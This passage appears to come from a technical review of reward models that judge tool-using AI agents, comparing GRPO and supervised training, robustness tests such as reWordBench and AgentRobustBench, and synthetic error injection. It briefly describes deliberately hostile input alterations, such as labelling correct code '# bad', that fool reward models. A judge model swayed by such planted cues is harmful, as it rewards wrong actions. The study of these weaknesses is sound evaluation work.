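If GRPO started from Base, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GTA from 38.1% to 84.7%. The first 25 points of that rise would only restore the untrained model's accuracy of 63.5%, which is the kind of repair that Jin and colleagues describe, and the other 21 would be a gain over the untrained model. If GRPO started from CoT, the repair would be about 8 points.

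Base and GRPO probably also differ in how much they reason when tested. Base was trained on verdicts alone, while the GRPO judge could write up to 4,096 tokens during training, and their shared test prompt allows a reasoning model to think before it answers. CoT also reasons, but only briefly. If GRPO reasons at length and Base doesn't, part of the gap between them comes from GRPO's extra reasoning at test time.

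The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was five times lower for GRPO than for SFT. GRPO also had a KL penalty, which SFT lacked. Both settings keep a model closer to its starting point, and SFT could use both. SFT with a lower learning rate or a KL penalty might therefore have kept more of the untrained model's accuracy on GTA.

If reinforcement learning mainly made the judge more robust, its advantage over SFT should be larger on held-out benchmarks than on training benchmarks. The table shows GRPO's lead over each supervised judge, in percentage points.

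| Benchmark | Used for training | Lead over Base | Lead over CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Yes | +38.7 | +28.7 |
| ToolSandbox | Yes | −7.7 | −13.0 |
| GTA | No | +46.6 | +29.6 |
| ToolTalk | No | +8.2 | +16.4 |

GRPO's average lead is larger on the held-out benchmarks, by 12 points against Base and 15 against CoT. But its lead over CoT is almost the same on BFCL, which supplied training pairs, as on GTA, which didn't. Whatever helped GRPO on GTA, perhaps longer reasoning, may have helped it just as much on new pairs from BFCL. If so, the gain is better described as a general improvement in judging than as robustness to new tools.

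ToolSandbox is the exception. It supplied more than half of the training pairs, yet the GRPO judge gets 91 of the benchmark's 130 test pairs right, compared with 101 for Base and 108 for CoT. The 17-pair gap between GRPO and CoT is probably real, since chance would produce one that large no more than about 4% of the time. GRPO training therefore seems to have made the judge worse on this benchmark than either Base or CoT, its two possible starting points.

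The results would support the claim about spurious correlations if the supervised judges had learned to recognise something in ToolSandbox's pairs, such as the annotating model's style, and GRPO had replaced part of this with reasoning about the tools. Accuracy would then fall on ToolSandbox and rise elsewhere. However, BFCL's training pairs also include corrections by an annotating model, and GRPO improved accuracy a great deal there. A difference in prompt or reasoning length could also produce this mixture of gains and losses.

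### The missing runs

The experiment was small enough that further runs would not be very expensive. Five would help most:

| Missing run | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| More SFT, using as much computation as GRPO | The algorithm from the amount of training |
| GRPO from the untrained Qwen3-4B | New skill from repair of the damage done by SFT |
| SFT on the judge's own correct reasoning | The reward from the use of the model's own text |
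| Untrained model and Base, with GRPO's prompt and room to reason | Training from extra reasoning at test time |
| Several repeats of each method | Real differences from luck in training |

Training Base with as much computation as GRPO could overfit the judge, because it would take a great many more passes through the same pairs. GRPO generated 542 × 8 = 4,336 responses in its single pass through the data, and many of them may have been long. Base saw 1,084 training examples in its two passes, each with a target of a few tokens. It would be fairer to save checkpoints during the longer training, choose one using separate validation pairs from another benchmark, and compare it with GRPO.

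The third run is the most informative about the mechanism. The untrained model would write several verdicts with reasoning for each pair, a program would discard the wrong ones, and SFT would train the model on the rest. This keeps the model's own wording and the check on the verdict but leaves out the penalty for wrong answers. If the resulting judge did as well on GTA as one trained with GRPO, a developer could get the same benefit with simpler software.

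A few repeated training runs would be enough to check the largest differences. Suppose the held-out scores of judges trained the same way have a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the difference between two methods, with $n$ runs each, is then $5\sqrt{2/n}$. With one run each, this is 7.1 points. GRPO's 23-point lead over CoT on the held-out average would still be convincing, at more than three standard errors, but its 8.2-point lead over Base on ToolTalk would be barely more than one. Four runs each would reduce the standard error to 3.5 points and make the 8.2-point lead reasonably clear, though the small number of test pairs would still add uncertainty. The true standard deviation could be larger or smaller than 5 points, and the repeated runs could be used to estimate it.

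### Evidence from general reward models

Researchers have made better-controlled comparisons with reward models for chat, code and mathematics. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge first by distillation, meaning SFT on reasoning written by stronger models, and then by GRPO with a reward for the correct verdict. It compares this method with SFT on verdicts alone, using the same data and starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The benchmarks are RewardBench and two other general tests of reward models.

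| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on verdicts | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% | 77.4% |
| Distillation, then SFT on verdicts | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% | 77.8% |
| Distillation, then GRPO | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

The training method makes little difference on RewardBench, but on RMB the version trained with GRPO scores about 7 points higher.

Reinforcement learning accounts for roughly half of the improvement over SFT on verdicts. A judge trained only with the distillation stage, on about 9,000 examples, averaged about 79%, already better than SFT on verdicts with the full data. Reinforcement learning added about 2 more points. Learning to reason before answering therefore helped even when the judge learned it through SFT.

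*Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025) compares judges trained to reason before answering, using reinforcement learning and no written rationales, with judges trained to answer directly. Both groups started from the same models and used the same training data. The judges that reasoned did better, most clearly on questions that themselves require reasoning. Like the comparison between ToolPRM-GRPO and ToolPRM-Base, this one does not separate the effect of the training method from that of thinking longer at test time.

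Li, Tu and colleagues used TRBench-BFCL to test two judges that had not been trained for tool use. RRM-32B, from the Reward Reasoning Model project, scored 64.5%, while the 32B version of RM-R1 scored 56.3%. On parallel calls, the gap was 19 points. The judges differed this much even though both started from the same open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model, and both were then trained with reinforcement learning.

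M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge trained with SFT, also scored 56.3%, with less than half as many parameters as RM-R1. The scoring rule was the same for all three judges. Reinforcement learning on general preferences evidently does not guarantee good transfer to tool calls. Training data and prompt seem to matter at least as much.

Li, Tu and colleagues' own judges show the same thing from another side. They trained four Qwen3 models with GRPO on the same 30,000 tool-use pairs, and the gains depended on how the starting model reasons:

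| Starting model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (no thinking mode) | 59.7% | 66.9% | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 59.4% | 68.9% | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 59.3% | 68.9% | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 57.6% | 71.9% | 14.3 |

The model with the longest reasoning scored slightly below the others before reinforcement learning and highest after it. Li, Tu and colleagues conclude that a greater capacity to explore can matter more than a good starting score. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning selects among ways of reasoning the model already has, since there are more to select from when a model tries more of them. Four models are too few to establish this, and the newest thinking model may be better in other respects.

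The prompt also contributed to the gain. It lists criteria for judging a tool call, including which errors to penalise. When Li, Tu and colleagues trained the best model without these criteria, using the same algorithm and pairs, its average response shrank from 1,204 to 694 tokens and its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 68.7%. About a fifth of the gain therefore depended on the criteria.

None of these four models has a supervised counterpart trained on the same pairs, so the results can't show that supervised training would have done worse.

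### Scores, comparisons and the 17.94% gain

The training task can matter as much as the algorithm. Li, Tu and colleagues first trained a pointwise model, which scored one answer at a time. After it did poorly on new tasks, they switched to training a model to compare answers.

A pointwise model can predict its training scores fairly well without checking the answer. Suppose the rule that produces those scores gives an average of 0.9 to tasks that need one tool call and 0.4 to tasks that need five. The model can then predict the scores by estimating how many calls each task needs. A model that does this will fail on a new dataset where the averages are different, and it will give two answers to the same task the same score.

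Comparisons remove this shortcut. Suppose a model's score is the sum of a part $f(x)$ that depends only on the task and a part $g(x,y)$ that depends on the answer too. The difference between the scores of two answers to the same task is

$$\bigl(f(x)+g(x,y_1)\bigr)-\bigl(f(x)+g(x,y_2)\bigr) = g(x,y_1)-g(x,y_2).$$

The task's contribution cancels out, so the model can lower its training loss only by learning something about the answers. It may still learn the wrong thing, such as a preference for longer answers.

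A model can learn from comparisons and still score answers one at a time, as Agarwal and colleagues' reward model does. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) also did this with reinforcement learning in *J1*, using preference pairs to train both a judge that compares answers and a judge that scores them individually.

The published version of the Qwen team's work could help compare training methods. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) use the same 30,000 pairs for generative and discriminative models, and report gains of up to 17.94%. In the abstract, they attribute this maximum to "models from the Qwen3-4B/8B series", which could mean either type. The 14.28% in the 2025 version came from a generative model trained with GRPO.

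The size of the gain depends on whether the trained model is generative or discriminative, because a generative judge must be right in both orders to score. A gain of 17.94 points would take the starting model that scored 57.6% in 2025 to 75.5%. If the trained model is generative, and judges guess when unsure, its accuracy with each pair shown once would have risen from about 72% to 84%, a gain of 12 points. If it is discriminative, its accuracy is 75.5% under either rule, so its gain over the same untrained generative judge would be only about 4 points with each pair shown once.

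If the largest gain belongs to a discriminative model, the best result on these pairs probably came from supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, because developers normally train discriminative models with the Bradley–Terry loss and not with GRPO.

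## What happens when tool names, descriptions or feedback are altered?

A controlled alteration changes one thing and keeps the task the same, unlike a new benchmark, which changes several things at once. If a judge reverses its verdict when a developer rewords a tool description, it was relying on the wording.

Reward models for chat, code and mathematics often fail tests that alter their inputs. Tool-using agents handle rewording well, but they often make mistakes when a tool's name is misleading or a call returns an error.

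### Rewording the input to a reward model

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the examples in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some alterations follow a fixed template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answer. Others imitate ordinary noise, with paraphrases, typos, or translation into Spanish and back. The rest each target one kind of task, for example by renaming the variables in a Python program.

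An answer in stray quotation marks may deserve a slightly lower score, so Wu and colleagues look mainly at rankings. If $r(x,y_+) > r(x,y_-)$ held before the alteration, it should still hold after both answers are altered in the same way.

The tests covered seven discriminative and three generative reward models, all near the top of RewardBench. Both kinds lost accuracy when inputs were altered, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. Some alterations were deliberately hostile, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one, but milder ones also lowered accuracy.

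A reward model can score well on RewardBench's mathematics problems by relying on the answer's format instead of its correctness. The correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The annotating model's style could mislead a reward model trained on ToolPRMBench in the same way.

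Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an example and its paraphrase. They call this version regularised.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Regularised, original | Regularised, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
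| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The regularised model loses less accuracy than the standard model in all four parts, including under alterations it had not trained on. However, part of the reason is that it starts with lower accuracy on the original examples. On Safety, it drops 5.8 points instead of 9.2, yet it is still less accurate than the standard model on the altered examples. Comparing the models therefore requires looking at accuracy after the alteration as well as the size of the drop.

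Simply adding paraphrases to the training data helped less. On Chat, it raised accuracy on the altered examples to 80.8%, compared with 82.6% for the regularised model.

### Applying the same test to tool calls

reWordBench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, but not tool calls. The same goes for later work that reuses it, such as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which compares training methods for reward models built on Gemma and Qwen.

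TRBench-BFCL includes one alteration, the order of the two candidates, but its totals don't show how much order matters. Agarwal and colleagues also used random function names, but to make training data, not to test a judge.

A renaming test would be easy to build from existing pairs. In the file-copying example, a program could replace `cp` with `f7` in the tool list, the history and both candidate actions, and leave the description unchanged. The correct action would stay the same, as long as the description contains everything the agent needs to know.

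This would also help explain why strong general models score below 50% on ToolPRMBench's BFCL pairs. If the models are following Unix conventions, replacing the familiar command names should raise their accuracy. If the labels are wrong, renaming should make little difference.

### Four kinds of alteration for agents

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides only indirect evidence about reward models for tool use, because it tested agents, and an agent that acts well does not necessarily judge well. A judge sees both candidates, which may make a misleading tool easier to spot. Seeing both may also make the judge more likely to choose a wrong candidate that an agent would never have considered.

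Zhou and colleagues took 199 single-turn tasks from five benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, producing 3,522 altered cases. They tested 21 models, mostly open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A program, rather than a language model, checked the tool calls.

The alterations fall into groups that match the parts of a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. "Reward" here means information about a tool's cost or speed and is unrelated to reward models.

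| Class | What changes | Types | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos in the request, or new wording for the request, tool descriptions or parameter descriptions | 4 | Under 5 points |
| Action | Extra tools that share the right tool's name or do something similar | 6 | 10–20 points |
| Reward | Names and stated costs or response times that make the right tool harder to identify | 6 | About 40 points |
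| Transition | An error in place of the result of the first call, such as a timeout or a rate limit | 6 | About 30 points |

Rewording the tool descriptions had little effect, with changes from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 1.5. Typos in the request caused losses of 3 to 13 points. Some of that loss may not be the agent's fault, since in at least one case the typos were in the names of a patient and a doctor, which the agent needed as arguments.

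MisDesc, an alteration in the reward class, adds a phrase such as "Please use a cost-effective option" to the request and a similar tool to the list. The agent should choose by the costs in the descriptions, but the added tool may have a name ending in "_Budget". Across the reward class, the most common mistake was to pick a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description gave a higher cost. MisDesc changes what the user wants as well as how the tools are presented, but it still tests whether an agent goes by the description or the name, and a judge faces the same choice.

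### Training in a varied environment

Roboticists often train a robot in a simulator that randomly varies friction, lighting or sensor noise, so that the real world is more likely to resemble conditions the robot has already encountered. They call this domain randomisation. Zhou and colleagues applied it to ToolRL, an existing method that trains an agent with GRPO and rewards correct tool names and parameters.

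They kept ToolRL's code and its starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but replaced its 4,000 unaltered training examples with about the same number of altered ones, drawn equally from the 16 observation, action and reward types. They left transition errors out of training because these errors occur only when a tool runs.

The table compares the resulting 3B agent with three others, including LoopTool-8B, a larger agent trained with reinforcement learning. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

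| Agent | Unaltered tasks | MisDesc |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, varied training | 64.3% (57.8–70.8%) | 46.1% (36.3–55.9%) |
| 3B, unvaried training | 63.8% (57.3–70.3%) | 19.6% (12.2–27.0%) |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4% (65.1–77.7%) | 37.3% (27.5–47.1%) |
| o4-mini | 70.9% (64.6–77.2%) | 60.8% (51.0–70.6%) |

LoopTool-8B does better on unaltered tasks and the varied 3B agent does better on MisDesc, but the two agents' intervals overlap in both cases. The scores imply that MisDesc covers 102 tasks, of which the 3B agent got 47 right and LoopTool-8B got 38. A difference of nine would be convincing only if there were about 17 tasks or fewer that one agent got right and the other got wrong, and there are probably more because the agents were trained so differently. The drops from the unaltered score are also approximate, because that score covers all 199 tasks, not just these 102.

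The comparison between the two 3B agents provides much stronger evidence. They started from the same model, used the same training code and scored almost the same on unaltered tasks, but varied training raised the number of correct MisDesc answers from 20 to 47. Each agent was trained only once, and the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Still, the 26-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of tasks.

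However, this agent had trained on MisDesc with other tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends to an unfamiliar alteration by training another agent on observation and action changes only. Its accuracy on the whole reward class was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after unvaried training. Accuracy reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size included reward changes, so just over a third of the gain appeared without training on that class. The 4.2-point gain is uncertain because the six reward types reuse many of the same tasks.

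Larger models don't avoid the problem. LoopTool-32B scored 77.9% on unaltered tasks, the highest of all, but only 33.3% on MisDesc.

### Why an unvaried environment can leave an agent fragile

Reinforcement learning may make a model less dependent on the wording of its training data, but the reward can only correct mistakes that occur during training. Suppose one agent picks the tool whose name best matches the request, and another reads the descriptions carefully. If they choose different tools in a share $d$ of the training tasks, and the careful reader is always right, its average reward is higher by $d$. When names and descriptions always agree, $d = 0$ and both agents get the same reward. GRPO then does not favour careful reading, and since reading takes more tokens, an agent in training may never learn to do it.

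In varied training, six of the 16 alterations belong to the reward class, so a tool's name and description can conflict in up to 37.5% of examples. An agent that relies on tool names now loses reward often enough for GRPO to discourage that behaviour.

The same reasoning applies to errors. An agent whose calls never fail during training gets no reward for retrying, so its ability to retry may weaken as training changes the model for other reasons. Zhou and colleagues' results for four versions of Qwen2.5-3B fit this explanation. The table shows accuracies calculated from the losses they report.

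| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Unaltered tasks | Reward class | Transition class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| Supervised, unaltered examples | 59.8% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, unaltered examples | 63.8% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| GRPO, altered examples | 64.3% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

Unvaried GRPO improved the agent slightly on unaltered tasks but made it worse at recovering from errors. The largest drop was after rate-limit errors, where successful recoveries fell from 38 in 199 to 14. With varied training the agent recovered 38 times, the same as the starting model. More than half of varied training's improvement over unvaried GRPO on transition errors is therefore an ability the starting model already had.

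Supervised training did far more damage than reinforcement learning, and the resulting agent recovered in only 25 of 1,194 cases. This supports the view that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's existing abilities, but the evidence comes from agents rather than reward models and includes only one supervised run.

Varied training seems to have helped mainly by making the agent more likely to try again. Failures on transition errors fell from 808 to 702. Those with no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while those with a wrong second call rose from 428 to about 462.

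The scoring rule also rewards persistence. An agent gets credit for repeating the correct call and none for telling the user that something went wrong, even after a message that the credentials are invalid or have expired. Many people would prefer to be told about the expired credentials. A reward model trained on these labels might learn to reward retries in general, including a second attempt at a payment that had gone through before the connection timed out.

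With that caution, AgentRobustBench could be used to test judges directly. It has a correct call for each altered task, and the 21 agents made many wrong calls that could be paired with the correct ones.

### Moving from tool search to finished tasks

An agent with thousands of tools available can't read every description, so it has to search for the ones it needs. In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to do this on StableToolBench, which has about 16,000 tools.

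In one test, Dai and colleagues changed only the number of tool descriptions each search returned, which was five during training. With 20, the 4B agent's selection score rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.0%. With 40, it fell to 41.2%, and the agents trained by other methods also got worse. A longer list is more likely to include the right tool, but it also adds distractions.

The selection score is F1, which combines precision (the share of selected tools that are correct) and recall (the share of correct tools that the agent selected):

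$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Dai and colleagues also tested the agents on AppWorld, a simulated environment with nine everyday apps and 457 functions. This changes far more than how the tools are presented, because many AppWorld functions alter a user's data and the training examples did not require the agent to track such changes. The agent under test selects the tools, and GPT-5-mini then writes and runs code that uses them.

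The results below are for agents built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All except the untrained one had reinforcement learning on StableToolBench.

| Method | Selection score (F1) | Tasks completed, of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, several searches | 32.7% | 14 |
| Search-R1 | 45.5% | 19 |
| GSPO | 47.8% | 13 |
| GDPO | 48.3% | 29 |
| MARAG-R1 | 46.3% | 11 |
| ToolSearcher | 51.4% | 35 |

GSPO, a relative of GRPO that adjusts its updates by the probability of a whole response, raised the selection score by 15 points but did not visibly improve task completion. The reported completion rate was 12.3%, compared with 13.3% for the untrained agent. That difference is a single task, so it is not evidence that GSPO made the agent worse.

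One reason may be that F1 gives partial credit. If the agent finds three of the four tools a task needs and no wrong ones, its F1 is about 86%, but GPT-5-mini may be unable to finish the task without the fourth. AppWorld tasks involve 9.5 functions on average, and GSPO's recall was only 41%. The two columns also come from different tasks, because the 147 tasks with labelled tools are not the ones GPT-5-mini had to complete.

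Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GSPO raised its tool-selection F1 on StableToolBench from 40.8% to 47.3% but lowered it in the new environment, AppWorld, from 43.6% to 40.0%. MARAG-R1 shows the same pattern, while Search-R1 and ToolSearcher improved selection on AppWorld by about 12 points. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent's skill at selecting tools carries over to a new environment.

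The choice of training reward seems to matter more. ToolSearcher rewards individual searches that find a needed tool for the first time, if other attempts at the same task missed it. When Dai and colleagues replaced these step-level rewards with a reward based only on the final selection, the 7B agent's searches found fewer of the needed tools. They report a loss of 22 points on StableToolBench and 39 on AppWorld, so the step-level rewards mattered more on AppWorld, where the agent had not trained.

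## Can synthetic data replace scarce labelled trajectories?

Developers of reward models for tool use already rely mostly on synthetic labels, which come from a program or a language model instead of a person. These labels are good enough to train useful reward models. But three of the four main ways of making them need a correct action or trajectory to start from, and the fourth copies a stronger model's labels, including the wrong ones.

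The cheapest method, which inserts mistakes into correct trajectories, has the weakest evidence behind it. When Li, Yao and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks, it helped a good deal on GTA but hardly at all on ToolTalk.

### Why step labels are expensive

A program can often check the outcome of a task, for example by comparing the final state of a file system with the correct one. Checking an individual step, however, usually requires someone who has read the whole history. In the file-copying example from BFCL, an annotator has to know the local rule for `cp` and which directory the agent is in.

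There are also many more steps than outcomes to label. The 1,000 trajectories in *AgentProcessBench* contain 8,509 steps, and two experts labelled each step, for a total of about 17,000 judgements. At two minutes per judgement, that would take about 570 hours of skilled work, not counting the time to settle disagreements.

Public tool-use datasets mostly contain correct trajectories, because people made them to teach agents what to do. Training a reward model on preference pairs also requires wrong actions, and these have to be mistakes that an agent might really make.

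### Planting mistakes in correct trajectories

For error injection, Li, Yao and colleagues give a language model the correct conversation, the tool descriptions and the type of mistake to make. The model then does three things:

1. It picks one of the agent's steps where a mistake is likely.
2. It writes a wrong version of that step, for example with the wrong tool, wrong parameters, invented information or the wrong response format.
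3. It returns the history before that step, the original action and the wrong one, with a short explanation of why the mistake is plausible.

In the file-copying example, the model might replace the `cd` call with a `cp` call that uses paths, and the original `cd` becomes the better action in the pair. The agent never has to run, so this takes less compute than online sampling. Li, Yao and colleagues base the method on *Self-Taught Evaluators*, in which Tianlu Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a judge without human preference labels. For the bad answers, Wang and colleagues used answers to a slightly different question.

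A developer who plants mistakes decides how common each kind is. In FC-RewardBench, where the errors came from real models, 43% of the wrong calls had a wrong parameter value and only 1% had the wrong output format. If the developer used the four kinds of mistake listed above equally often, a quarter of the judge's training pairs would be about format errors, which agents rarely make.

The same problem comes up with errors in logical reasoning. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a training set of 20,000 examples whose errors come from symbolic rule templates. Without adjustment, errors that the templates readily produce, such as confusing AND with OR, would dominate the set. The developers made the mix more even but kept these errors fairly common. They also kept rarer ones, such as circular references and missing prerequisites, so that the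 model would see failures that involve more than one step.

Injection can also let the wording reveal which action is better, because the better action always comes from the dataset and the worse one from the model that wrote the mistake.

### The test on GTA and ToolTalk

Li, Yao and colleagues made injected pairs from GTA and ToolTalk and trained two judges on them, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with GRPO. On GTA, both judges improved by more than 22% in relative terms. On ToolTalk, the GRPO judge improved marginally and the supervised judge got slightly worse.

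The strength of the GTA result depends on the baseline, which the written account of the experiment doesn't name. A 22% gain over any baseline above about 82% would exceed 100%, which rules out ToolPRM-GRPO, the judge trained on BFCL and ToolSandbox, because it scores 84.7%. The table shows what a gain of exactly 22% would mean for each candidate baseline.

| Possible baseline | Score on GTA | Score after a 22% gain |
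|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5% | 77.5% |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1% | 46.5% |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1% | 67.2% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7% | 103.3% (impossible) |

The untrained Qwen3-4B is the most natural baseline, since both judges are built on it. If it was the baseline, the gain is at least 17 of GTA's 118 pairs. Chance would produce a difference that large at most about one time in 20, and less often if training changed few verdicts. If the supervised judge's baseline was ToolPRM-Base, the judge would still score below the 50% expected from guessing, even after a 22% gain.

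If the untrained model is the baseline and both gains are close to 22%, the GRPO judge would score about 78% on GTA after training on GTA's own tasks with planted mistakes. ToolPRM-GRPO scored 84.7% without seeing any GTA tasks, after training on pairs from two other benchmarks that included agents' real mistakes. Planted mistakes in GTA tasks would therefore have helped the GRPO judge less than pairs from the other benchmarks did. They would have helped more in supervised training, because ToolPRM-Base fell to 38.1% on GTA after training on the other benchmarks. Li, Yao and colleagues don't report how many pairs with planted mistakes they used, which could change this comparison.

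The training pairs come from the benchmarks used for testing, so the experiment tests adaptation to a benchmark rather than transfer to an unfamiliar one. Adaptation is still useful to a developer who adds new tools and has a few dozen correct trajectories for them but no recorded mistakes. Injecting mistakes into those trajectories could produce training pairs within hours.

However, the test is fair only if the training and test pairs come from different tasks. For their main training set, Li, Yao and colleagues kept all pairs based on the same instruction on one side of the split, but they don't say whether they did this for the injected pairs. Overlap would matter a lot because an injected pair uses the benchmark's correct action as the better option. A test pair made from the same step by offline sampling would have the same history and the same better option, so the judge could have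 memorised the answer.

The ToolTalk result is some evidence against a large overlap of this kind, because a judge that had memorised the correct actions should have improved on both benchmarks. It is also some evidence that the judge did not rely on the clue in the wording, since the better action would be the benchmark's own text in both cases. But either explanation could still hold for GTA, where the wording may be easier to recognise or the overlap larger.

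Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that the value of synthetic data depends strongly on the task and environment, and that the data needs more realistic and varied mistakes. The ToolTalk test also has only 86 pairs, each worth 1.2 percentage points, so a slight loss and a marginal gain may each amount to a pair or two.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) offers indirect evidence that realism may not be enough. It tested three language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and sudoku. For each model and task, the researchers trained two versions that differed only in whether the worked solutions contained planted mistakes. Each planted mistake was followed by "AH!" and then the correct step. The training loss left out the wrong step, so that the model would learn to notice and fix mistakes without learning to make them.

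The researchers chose the planted mistakes after looking at the errors that models trained without them tended to make. The method still failed to teach the models to correct themselves, and more complex ways of choosing where to put the mistakes didn't help. A reward model has an easier job, because it judges an action and doesn't have to notice its own mistake midway through a solution. The finding therefore doesn't show that planting mistakes fails for reward models, but it is a reason to test them on naturally occurring errors even when the planted ones look realistic.

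### Collecting real mistakes

Agarwal and colleagues let models make the mistakes themselves. They argue that this captures subtle errors that would be hard to list in advance. Their method has five steps:

1. Take requests with known correct calls from public datasets. APIGen supplies single-turn requests, Schema-Guided Dialogue supplies conversations, and xlam-irrelevance supplies requests that the agent lacks the information to fulfil.
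2. Replace the function and parameter names with random strings, and reorder the keys in each tool's schema.
3. Have 11 open models answer each request.
4. Compare every output with the reference call and discard those that match exactly.
5. Keep one wrong output per request, so that no request dominates the training set.

This produced the 180,000 training examples for IBM's ToolRM, which probably cover a smaller number of different tasks. Li, Tu and colleagues count 60,000 tasks in the version of APIGen they used, while IBM's set has 85,000 single-turn examples. If IBM used the same release, some tasks must appear more than once, perhaps under different random names.

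The random names keep the 11 models from reciting memorised answers. If the reward model also trains on them, they could get it into the habit of reading tool descriptions, because it can't rely on a resemblance between a tool's name and the request. Tool-using agents often lacked this habit in *AgentRobustBench*. Agarwal and colleagues didn't train a version with the original names for comparison, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

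The method's weak point is the reference. If the reference call is wrong and a model gives the right one, the comparison treats the right call as the mistake, and the pair's label is reversed. Because the method keeps only disagreements, it can also concentrate such cases. Let $f$ be the share of wrong references and $a$ the share of requests that the answering model gets right. If the model never reproduces a wrong reference, the share of reversed pairs is

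$$\frac{fa}{(1-f)(1-a)+f}.$$

With 2% of the references wrong, this gives:

| Accuracy of the answering model | Reversed labels among the pairs kept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 7.4% |
| 95% | 27.5% |

A strong model makes few real mistakes, so incorrect references account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes. This problem should be mild in IBM's pool, which includes models as small as 0.5 billion parameters that fail on many requests. It would be much worse for a developer who collected errors only from strong agents to make the training pairs harder.

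Correct alternatives to the reference call have a similar effect. Suppose a weather tool returns temperatures in Celsius by default, and the reference sets `unit` to "celsius" anyway. A call that omits `unit` does the same thing, but it enters the training set as a mistake because it doesn't match the reference exactly. The reward model then learns to prefer one of two equally good calls.

### Scoring answers by rule

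Li, Tu and colleagues also start from public datasets and real model outputs, but they give partial credit instead of requiring an exact match.

Each conversation is first cut into segments that end with a message from the agent. Seven datasets with about 85,000 tasks yielded about 119,000 segments. A segment is kept only if the next message in the conversation doesn't report a failed call, and if the agent's calls fit the tools' schemas and contain no duplicates. The agent's message at the end of the segment serves as the reference, and five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B, each write a response to the conversation before it.

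A program compares each response with the reference. For two calls to the same function, the similarity is the number of arguments with identical names and values, divided by the number of distinct argument names in the two calls. For example, if the reference is `book_table` with `restaurant` set to "Luna", `people` set to 4 and `time` set to "19:00", a call that differs only in the value of `time` has a similarity of 2/3.

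| Candidate call | Identical arguments | Different names in either call | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same, but with "luna" in lower case | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| `people` is 5 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| `time` is missing | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| `people` is 5, and an unexpected `seating` is added | 2 | 4 | 2/4 |
| All three are right, and `seating` is added | 3 | 4 | 3/4 |

A pair made from the second and fourth candidates would train the judge to prefer one mistake to two. This is sensible, but the rule gives every argument the same weight. A payment with the right amount, currency and date but the wrong recipient scores 3/4, the same as a table booking with a harmless extra argument. The rule also ignores capitalisation, which can matter in file names, and treats "7 pm" and "19:00" as different.

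When the reference contains several calls, the program finds the best match for each one and averages the results. If $c_i^*$ are the $N$ calls in the reference and $\hat{C}$ is the set of calls in the response, the score is

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\hat{c}\in\hat{C}} \text{match}(c_i^*,\hat{c}),$$

where the match is 0 if the function names differ and the similarity of the arguments otherwise. The whole response scores 0 if it has the wrong number of calls or repeats a call exactly. A response without any calls scores 1 if the reference has none either.

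This average may not reflect a serious mistake. Suppose the user wants the same message sent to Ana and Ben, so the reference has two `send` calls. One response sends it to Ana and Cara, and another sends it to Ana and deletes Ben from the contacts. Both score 0.75. The second response's only `send` call is to Ana, so the program also compares that call with the reference call for Ben, where the text matches but the recipient doesn't, and it never checks the deletion.

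Li, Tu and colleagues use a simple filter to reduce the damage from bad references. They discard a task if all the usable responses score 1, because there is nothing to compare. They also discard it if none does, because the reference or the conversation is then probably faulty. A wrong reference can pass this filter only if at least one model reproduces it exactly. However, the filter also removes correctly labelled tasks that are too hard for all five models, where a good judge would be especially useful.

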